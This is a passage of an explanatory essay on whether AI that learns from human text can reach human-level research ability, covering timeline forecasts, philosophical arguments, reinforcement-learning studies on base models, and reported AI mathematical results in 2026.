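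Other people cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which TsviBT paraphrases as the claim that general methods which can use ever more computation beat methods in which researchers encode their own knowledge of a task. TsviBT disagrees with readers who conclude that only computing power matters, because someone still has to invent the general methods. The lesson could count against LLMs, because the text they learn from is full of human knowledge, or equally in their favor, because learning from text is a general method that has improved with more computation.

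Wyeth also thinks decades is the natural guess. The perceptron, an early neural network, dates from 1958, but neural networks did not become strikingly good at recognising images until 2012.

Ruthenis and Byrnes expect a shorter wait and a more sudden arrival. Ruthenis guesses 5 to 15 years from March 2025, or 2030 to 2040, and Byrnes says probably 5 to 25 years, or 2030 to 2050. Both think LLMs will remain useful tools until someone finds a different approach, which Ruthenis says might be only a slight change to the design of LLMs. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI could reach human level by learning on something like a single gaming graphics card. He guesses that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research.

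These dates are later than the AI Futures Project's but not later than the surveys'. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for AGI, the last year in Byrnes's range. The most recent AI Impacts date for HLMI, 2042, is later than all of Ruthenis's range. So someone can accept the imitation objection without forecasting an especially late date. If Byrnes is right, a slowdown in LLM progress wouldn't be reassuring either, because the decisive work would be happening outside LLM research. TsviBT considers a median of 2029 overconfident, but says the same of anyone who gives AGI less than a 0.05% chance by that year.

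### Consciousness, Turing's test and unreliability

A forecast of human-level AI is about what systems will be able to do. Claims about AI's nature, or whether it has a mind, affect the forecast date only if they imply that AI will fail at something.

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing wanted the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not intend it as a definition of intelligence, as Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?*. He also foresaw the worry about imitation and compared the game to an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

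Whether AI has passed the Turing test depends on the judge. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Rapaport distinguishes a friendly chat from aggressive questioning by an expert. Gilestro reports in *The Mimicry Trap* that judges in one experiment took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people, and that GPT-4.5 later passed a version closer to Turing's own. A critic may be right that passing proves nothing about thinking, but this affects only forecasts whose definition includes a Turing test, such as the harder Metaculus question.

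In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for its symbols. Searle concludes that following such rules is not enough for understanding. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, replies that no single region of the brain understands language either, although the whole brain does. Forecasters don't have to settle this, because Searle stipulates that nobody outside the room could fault the answers. A room that did AI research equally well would be a Superhuman AI Researcher even if nothing in it understood the work. The same reasoning applies to a machine without consciousness.

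The philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment is closer to the imitation objection. Block imagined a machine that stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation and passes Turing's test by looking them up. Nobody could build it, because a conversation of 100 words, with only ten choices for each word, has 10^100 versions, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A real lookup machine could cover only a tiny share of conversations and would fail at the rest, so the claim that an LLM works this way does predict failures.

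Gilestro shows that LLMs can't be pure lookup tables. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes, and he estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, so the model is roughly 30 to 100 times smaller than the text. It has no room for every word, so it must have extracted general patterns. But this doesn't refute Ruthenis, since patterns can be general enough to save space and still work only on problems close to the training examples.

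Unreliability alone doesn't show that a system imitates. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, asking it three times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

Repetition doesn't help if the model always fails on the same kind of problem, and Mitchell gives examples of such systematic errors. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, all the models they tested did substantially worse. Another network became accurate at recognising malignant skin lesions partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions than of benign ones.

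If the imitation objection is right, we should expect errors of this kind, because a small change can move a problem away from the training examples without making it harder for a person. Mitchell wrote in June 2026 that strange failures had persisted as models improved. If these failures become rare, premise 2 will be harder to defend.

### Whether anything could prove the objection wrong

Gilestro thinks that "mere mimicry" is usually a way of dismissing evidence. In what he calls the mimicry trap, critics define real intelligence so that a machine cannot qualify, and then treat every success as a better imitation. He compares them to the people who doubted Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in eighteenth-century Boston. By his account, eighteen prominent men questioned her before certifying that she had written her own poems, and sceptics then held her education against her. He stresses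 that the moral stakes are not comparable, but he thinks both groups count learning from one's surroundings as evidence against ability, although every human expert learned that way.

His checklist for spotting the trap includes asking critics what evidence would change their minds, whether they would apply the same standard to people, and whether they have changed their criteria after a machine met them. Some critics do badly on these questions. According to Gilestro, the philosopher Luciano Floridi defines intelligence as processing meaning, classifies LLMs as processing only form, and concludes that they have no intelligence at all, a conclusion that no achievement could change.

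But the checklist also counts it as a warning sign when critics look at how a system works as well as what it does. Critics should look at both, because anyone who knew how the network that relied on rulers reached its answers could have predicted that it would go wrong on photographs without one. Gilestro partly accepts this and says that the right response to such a worry is to test the system on unfamiliar cases.

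Gilestro goes too far in calling the charge of memorisation unfalsifiable, because researchers have tested it. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Equal results on both would have been evidence against memorisation. Gilestro himself describes mathematicians who searched a model's reasoning for signs that it had retrieved a known solution.

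The forecasting critics have also named some tests in advance, though not always willingly. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt told TsviBT that the best way to persuade people with short timelines would be to specify what AI won't be able to do soon, clearly enough for someone else to judge. TsviBT offered three things:

- come up with many mathematical concepts on its own that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
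- do insightful science on its own;
- match the LLMs of the time with 300 times less training data.

Only the data test sets a numerical limit. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would allow 50 billion tokens. TsviBT worried that a developer could pass it on a technicality by training a small model on the internal activity of a large one, and that anyone who rejected the result would be accused of moving the goalposts. A judge could prevent this by also counting the large model's training data. The mathematical test needs expert judgment, but mathematicians make similar judgments whenever they review a paper. It requires many concepts because a simple program could print endless definitions, a few of which might be useful. The third test, "insightful science", is the vaguest.

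TsviBT has also given up a test he proposed in 2023, which was to remove everything related to angular momentum from an LLM's training data and see whether the model could learn to reason about it from examples. In 2025 Tarleton predicted that a reasoning model would soon succeed. TsviBT replied that he wouldn't be very surprised and that his example had been confused. This looks like moving the goalposts, although nobody had run the experiment and the difficulty he raised is real. A concept develops out of many others, so it is unclear whether the experimenters should also remove the cross product, the vector operation that physicists use to define angular momentum.

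He also objects to the demand for tests. People often rely on judgments they can't reduce to a test, such as whether a defendant acted with intent, and he thinks he should be able to start a discussion from the judgment that LLMs plainly don't understand things. That is reasonable in a conversation, but it doesn't help a forecaster who judges the same systems differently.

Wyeth set a lower bar, writing that it would "completely change" his mind if an LLM were the main contributor to a correct and at least somewhat novel physics or mathematics paper. Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the other predictions in *A Bear Case* might no longer hold. One commenter complained that otherwise only AGI itself would convince Ruthenis. Another defended the high bar because chess and Turing's test had once seemed to require general intelligence but turned out not to. The same commenter admitted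 that people who accept only such demanding tests may get no warning before AGI arrives.

TsviBT similarly argues that when an AI succeeds at a task, people are right to raise their estimate of the system's general intelligence, but should also lower their estimate of how much the task required. This reasoning is sound, and critics can use it to defend the claim that the system lacks the human ability. But each time they do, they weaken premise 3, because they concede that one more kind of intellectual work doesn't need that ability. If they explain enough successes this way, there will be little left that human-level AI has to do and an imitator can't.

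In a comment on the 2023 post, Ben Pace took TsviBT's argument to imply that within three years no language model would produce a new and useful concept that became widely adopted in an existing field. TsviBT roughly agreed, apart from marginal cases in which an LLM only helped. That period ended in the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI announced its mathematical advance. If mathematicians confirm the result, it will bear directly on Wyeth's test and on Ruthenis's exception for mathematics. It would not contradict the prediction TsviBT accepted unless it also contained a concept that other mathematicians adopt, and even then it would have come slightly too late.

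## Whether training on human work can only copy it

Researchers have examined whether a network that learns by predicting what people wrote can at best become a perfect copy of those people. They have used arguments about the training task, as well as controlled experiments, mostly on models far smaller than today's leading systems. The results bear on the first two premises of the imitation objection, which are that current systems get their abilities mainly by reproducing human work, and that this has not given them the ability people used to produce it.

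### Predicting a text and writing one

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each row shows the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the row "8,633, 89, 97" only had to multiply. A model that has read 8,633 and must predict the rest has to find the factors, which is much harder. Yudkowsky acknowledges that no LLM could do this for very large primes.

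Predicting ordinary text can also take more understanding than writing it. Scientists can report the results of an experiment after seeing them, but a reader would have to understand the subject better than they did to predict those results in advance. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes a good understanding of that person.

Yudkowsky concludes that pretraining does not stop rewarding improvement once a model reaches the human level. Several commenters accepted this but disputed his further claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". A task's difficulty depends on how well one has to do it, and predicting text moderately well may be easier than being a competent person. Knowing that the penalty always leaves room for improvement also isn't enough to predict how far a particular network will get, so the direct approach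 to forecasting has to measure the remaining error. Producing convincing text is also easier than predicting a particular text. For example, a model can write a plausible row of the list by choosing two primes first. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one reason for thinking that imitation must stop at the human level, but it doesn't settle whether LLMs have the abilities that premise 2 denies them.

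Human brains learn partly by prediction too. Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people predict the next piece of sensory data in the same sense that an AI predicts the next piece of text. Byrnes, who thinks human-level AI will need a more brain-like design, sees a difference in how the two use their predictions. He describes pretraining in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) as turning observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the data is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. A person who hears a remark learns something about the speaker but may decide that the remark is silly. People copy others when they want to, and if someone they despise takes up skateboarding, they may become less likely to try it.

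Byrnes therefore attributes about 99% of an LLM's competent behaviour to imitation. He illustrates this with guesses about a difficult proof. An untrained network might produce the correct answer with a probability of 10^−50, rising to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Counted in doublings, pretraining contributes

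log₂(10^−3 / 10^−50) ≈ 156

and all the later training contributes log₂(0.30 / 0.001), or about 8. On these figures pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings. But this way of counting favours pretraining, because most of the 156 doublings separate random characters from readable mathematics, and a fluent but wrong proof needs nearly all of them too. The last eight turn a model that is right once in a thousand attempts into one that is right almost a third of the time. Byrnes himself says that his rule of thumb might stop holding if developers scale up reinforcement learning enough.

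### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on games by weak players on the website Lichess and measured how well the models played. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, and its only information about which moves were good was the result of each game.

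The models' strength depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects each move. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it has learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. Near zero, the model that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and the one that had learned from players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The third model did no better than the best players it had learned from.

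A model that predicts perfectly learns the average of its teachers' habits. If *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the probabilities that *k* players give a certain move, the model learns

(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ) / *k*

Picking moves with these averaged probabilities can't beat the best player, because the expected result is also just an average. Lowering the temperature changes this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three players finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder peculiar to that player. The average gives the best move 40% and each of the three blunders 20%. A temperature of *τ* raises every probability to the power 1/*τ* and then rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.25, the chance of the best move becomes

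0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.84

so the model finds the move twice as often as any of its teachers. It works like a majority vote in which the players' individual errors cancel out. But if all three players make the *same* blunder 60% of the time, lowering the temperature to 0.25 makes the model choose that blunder about 84% of the time.

The effect therefore depends on teachers who make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that, in positions common enough to compare, the moves of the group rated up to 1500 varied less than those of the weaker groups. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not just an erratic version of one rated 2000. This plausibly explains why the third model didn't improve, although three models are too few to establish it.

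A model can also combine the strengths of the different people it learns from. If one chess player is good at openings, another is good at endgames, and both move at random otherwise, a model trained on their games will favor good moves in both openings and endgames. LLMs learn from people in every profession, so they should benefit from this more than a chess model does. Much professional work consists of applying known methods without mistakes, and a system that averaged out individual errors could do that work better than most of the people it learned from.

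This doesn't help with a problem that nobody has solved, because none of the answers in the vote is correct. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues state that their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of human experts. The chess models show that a system can outperform everyone it imitates while using only what some of them already knew. This is compatible with premise 2, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend for any job that can be done well with existing knowledge.

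### What the models learn inside

A model could predict chess moves from memorised sequences or by keeping track of the game. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mapped the internal activity of one of their models, positions where White was winning were separated from those where Black was winning. A map like this shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to predict moves.

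An earlier paper, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), tested this more directly. The researchers trained a small network, later known as Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, although it had been given only lists of moves. When they edited this activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. It had therefore formed an internal model of the board and was using it to predict moves. But Othello has exact rules and only 64 squares, so the result doesn't establish that LLMs form equally complete models of the wider world.

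Gilestro, who criticised the charge of "mere mimicry" in general, thinks this kind of evidence is incompatible with crude versions of the charge but does not settle whether LLMs understand anything. He makes his strongest claims about complete systems with tools and memory, and claims very little for base models.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated how strongly each of five million pretraining documents influenced the answers of two LLMs. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they rarely did, and documents that influenced the answer to one question tended to influence answers to others of the same type, often because they demonstrated the method. The models had apparently learned procedures that they could apply to new numbers, but people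 had written those procedures down and the questions were easy.

A learned procedure can also be narrower than it looks. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of several familiar tasks. For example, they tested addition in base nine instead of base ten. In base nine, 25 + 16 equals 42, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but made many more mistakes in base nine. The models did worse on most of the altered tasks but usually still beat chance, so they had learned more than the usual answers but not the full principle behind them.

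Newer open models have shown an unevenness similar to GPT-4's. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects mathematics problems that models with up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The problems cover ordinary school topics, and their median difficulty for people, as GPT-5 estimated it, is 4 out of 10. Even the 41 problems that every base model tested failed to solve are rated 6.5 at most. This fits Ruthenis's picture of skills as isolated points, since the problems are hard for these models without being especially hard for people.

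Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of two stronger models, GPT-5-Mini and o4-mini-high, had solved in two attempts. The weaker models' failures on these problems therefore don't reflect a limit that all LLMs share. The filter was meant to remove problems with faulty answers, so it doesn't show how much more the stronger models can do in general.

### Base models with many attempts

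Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards correct results, whether or not they resemble human work. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to reach superhuman strength in board games, learning from scratch by playing against itself, and found new strategies. Language models start from human text, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then teaches them new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

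The usual test is a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

The next table applies this to two problems, with invented success rates.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
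|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made this model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it solves fewer problems than the base model when each gets 100 attempts per problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, while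 the score for 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score, since the answer to a mathematics problem may be a simple number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved in a set of school mathematics. The base model had given at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where code has to pass a series of tests and a guess is very unlikely to succeed. They also found that the base model already gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions.

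*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later reported a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model had failed them when given a single attempt at each, always choosing the most probable next word. When allowed more attempts, the model solved 60% of the problems within four and all 29 within 64, even before reinforcement learning. Much of the early gain from reinforcement learning came from formatting answers correctly. Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the reasoning modestly, raising accuracy from 30% to about 41% under a marking scheme that ignored format.

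Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how few of a model's word choices have to change to get most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Their base model solved 10.0% of a set of competition problems on a single attempt, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next word or word fragment differed, they used the trained model's choice. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the score to 18.4%, about 90% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%.

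The result for "Alright" is good evidence that the base model already had some of the missing ability, because one ordinary word can't contain mathematical knowledge. The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each replacement affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and the combined solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. A strong chess player who took over a weak player's game for one move in 25, at the right moments, might also win most of the games. Choosing those moments and moves would still take considerable skill, which the trained model supplied in this experiment.

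### Problems that the base model never solves

In *ProRL*, by contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning, if it runs for long enough on varied tasks, lets a model solve problems that its base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested two versions of the resulting model, Nemotron, on problems that its base model had failed 1,024 times, and gave them the same number of attempts. For comparison, they also tested two models that had learned by imitating a stronger one (distillation).

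| Model | Further training | Problems its base model failed | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron, version 1 | Prolonged reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron, version 2 | Prolonged reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning with more exploration | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
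| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Some of the smaller gains could be luck. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. The same model, without any further training, would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 new attempts. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 21 problems that Skywork-OR1 solved, so reinforcement learning can probably extend a model's abilities, though not by much in these cases.

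Distillation extended it far more. The comparison is inexact because the models and their training differed, but Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Imitation added the most ability in both studies, although critics usually treat it as the method that can't add any. The student's new abilities were ones its teacher already had, so distillation can't explain how the strongest models got theirs.

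Reinforcement learning has trouble with very hard problems because it learns only from the model's own successes. Yue and colleagues gave their models eight attempts at each training problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have at least one success in only 0.8% of such groups. When all eight attempts fail, training has no good solution to reinforce. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others. Training then concentrates on the problems the base model could already solve quite often, and the model becomes less likely to solve the rest.

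Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from its base model, which keeps training stable but discourages solutions that the base model would rarely produce. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) replaced the usual penalty with one that allows such solutions, and reports success on problems that the base models could not solve. Removing the penalty isn't enough. Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared training methods, and the base model still solved more problems than the trained models when given many attempts.

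### New combinations of old skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the player can make 15 as (3 × 9) − (5 + 7), or 21 as 3 × (9 − (7 − 5)). The first solution joins two separate steps, and the second nests each step inside another. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on and used solution structures that were not in its training. It learned the balanced structures first and remained unreliable on some of the deeply nested ones.

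Results from other experiments differ on how far this goes. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately became good at each but nearly always failed problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Composition-RL* (2026) had more success by training models on pairs of problems where the second problem uses the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 40% to 69%.

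That gain may come partly from fewer slips. If the model has to get three parts right and its errors are independent, 40% accuracy on the chain implies about 74% on each part, and 69% implies about 89%. The model could therefore have improved this much by becoming more reliable on single problems, without any new skill at combining them. Park and colleagues' evidence is better in this respect because they looked at the structure of the solutions as well as the score.

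*Select and Improve* (2026) tested how models learn to combine skills. Its models could already solve the separate parts of some algebra problems. After seeing worked examples with two parts, they learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. The paper notes that an earlier study found the opposite, so examples may not always be necessary. When they are necessary, people or a stronger model must supply the first instance of a new combination before reinforcement learning can extend it.

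### Where the dispute stands

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a middle position as the current consensus. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems the base model already solves, but it may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the model can do. The survey also cites a proof that common training methods cannot make progress if a model never produces a correct answer. But "never" is a matter of degree, because an LLM gives almost any text some tiny probability, and even random typing would produce a correct proof after an astronomical number of attempts. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would have needed. If it would have needed 64, training has made the model more reliable, but if it would have needed 10^20, nobody could have got the solution from the base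 model, and calling the ability "already present" explains very little.

That question remains open for the leading systems. Most of the experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training, and outsiders can't compare the strongest commercial models with their base versions because they don't have access to them. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs, or training in which a model acts over many steps and sees the consequences, would change their result. Developers have since moved toward both. The evidence therefore supports premise 1 well for small models and less well for the systems behind the recent forecasts. All of these language-model experiments used pretrained models, so they give no reason to think that developers could remove the human text and keep the ability.

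Making a model succeed more reliably can also matter as much as giving it a new ability. If a program can check proofs, a company can run a base model 1,000 times and keep the one correct proof. Nobody can do that with a research plan that takes six months to test, or with a legal strategy that a client will use once. In such work, choosing the right answer is most of the skill. But reinforcement learning has made models better at choosing mainly on tasks where a program can check the result.

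## Whether AI has produced new intellectual work

The research AI has already done offers one way to test premise 3 of the imitation objection, that human-level AI needs the ability to form new concepts. When Wyeth wrote in early 2025 that LLMs had "never done anything important", people who disagreed could offer little more than anecdotes. For example, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that OpenAI's o1-pro model had suggested that current cancer therapies might exhaust immune cells by stimulating them too often. Outsiders couldn't tell how new the idea was. The evidence became much better in 2026, when AI companies began to announce solutions to famous open problems in mathematics.

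Research can be new in different ways. A *new answer* settles an open question with methods that experts already use on such questions. A *new combination* joins existing methods that nobody had put together for that purpose. A *new concept* is an idea that other researchers use on further problems. TsviBT and other critics mostly have this last kind in mind.

Placing a result on this scale takes judgment. In February 2026, mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof. They posed research questions and kept their own answers encrypted until people had submitted AI solutions. Experts soon questioned several solutions that had at first looked credible. Scientific American reported that originality was even harder to assess than correctness, and the mathematician Daniel Litt said that "nothing in math is totally without precedent".

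### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of open questions, which have become a popular test for AI. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder, he deleted the post after critics pointed out that the solutions were already in print. Over the following months, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, but Scientific American describes most of this help as an improved kind of literature search, which is useful but produces no new answers.

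AI has also become very good at hard problems whose answers people already know. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Open problems remain much harder. Epoch AI tested AI on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget, and the AI solved two.

Erdős's unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, he conjectured that this number can grow only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof applied ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

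In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the commentator vzocca argues that every technique in the proof was already known and only the decision to combine them was original. That makes the proof a new combination, and a valuable one, since specialists had had eighty years to try it. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, so they could understand what the model had done and build on it. A new concept would begin to spread in this way, but one round of improvements to the same problem is not enough to count as spreading.

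In August OpenAI published ten more results, from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computation for finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. One result concerned the soficity problem, which asks, roughly, whether finite structures can approximate every infinite group. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American, for *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that people were not at a stalemate on the problem, because two earlier papers had already brought them close. He thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians tried to credit those papers properly but that its publicity did not. The age of an open problem is therefore a poor measure of how much work an AI had to do to solve it, because people may recently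 have done most of that work.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity *ν*, under an outside force *f*, the main equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the smooth motion of a fluid can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official problem statement allows a smooth outside force in the versions that ask for a proof that smooth motion can break down.

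The problem is hard even when a force is allowed. One can choose a motion that becomes infinitely fast and use the equation to calculate the force it requires, but that force normally becomes infinite too. The motion must be one for which the other terms in the equation grow without limit yet cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to attempt this. They construct an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combine them into a solution that has a singularity. By 2023 they had made this work for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but combining the layers produced a rough force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that making the force smooth was the remaining problem,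 and that AI appears to have solved it.

OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), one group of about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's staff told different groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem, gave them an earlier AI result on the Euler equations and shared the most useful ideas between groups.

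Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled by the result but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. His comments suggest that the result is a new answer reached by extending a known method. The extension was hard, since the two people who knew the method best had not managed it, and it may combine techniques in a new way.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using the same approach with help from several AI models. OpenAI started its work after hearing a rumour about theirs. In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster alleges that the rumour led OpenAI to concentrate on the force, and he asks whether the company's models had learned from his private prompts. OpenAI replies that its researchers and agents saw none of the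 pair's unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects who deserves credit more than how novel the work is, because the agents could read a stored copy of the internet and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method.

Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the September proof, though Quanta Magazine was still waiting for further scrutiny. Some experts may also consider the proof's use of an outside force a loophole, because they usually think of the problem without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a singularity without an outside force too. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked the claim, and that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

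### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took on average about three hours each of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

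The collection shows what the model did at its best. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, as International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, that is

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%

The problems OpenAI left out may include some the model solved in uninteresting ways, so 9% is only a rough guide to its success rate. Given how much the problems and budgets differ, 9% is in the same range as the 3% (2 out of 68) on Epoch AI's Erdős problems.

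OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The withdrawals and revisions so far affect about 2% of the collection. The final share could be much higher, because many manuscripts have no Lean version and human experts need months or years to review a major proof. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

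Even if reviewers eventually reject many of the manuscripts, the rest would contain a large number of new answers across many fields. People rarely work in so many fields, and a system that knows the methods of all of them has an unusual advantage in finding ways to combine them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A more famous result followed in November. The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which thin out among larger numbers at a predictable average rate but appear at irregular intervals. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, determine how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the error in the estimate for primes up to *X* grows roughly as

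*X*^*θ*

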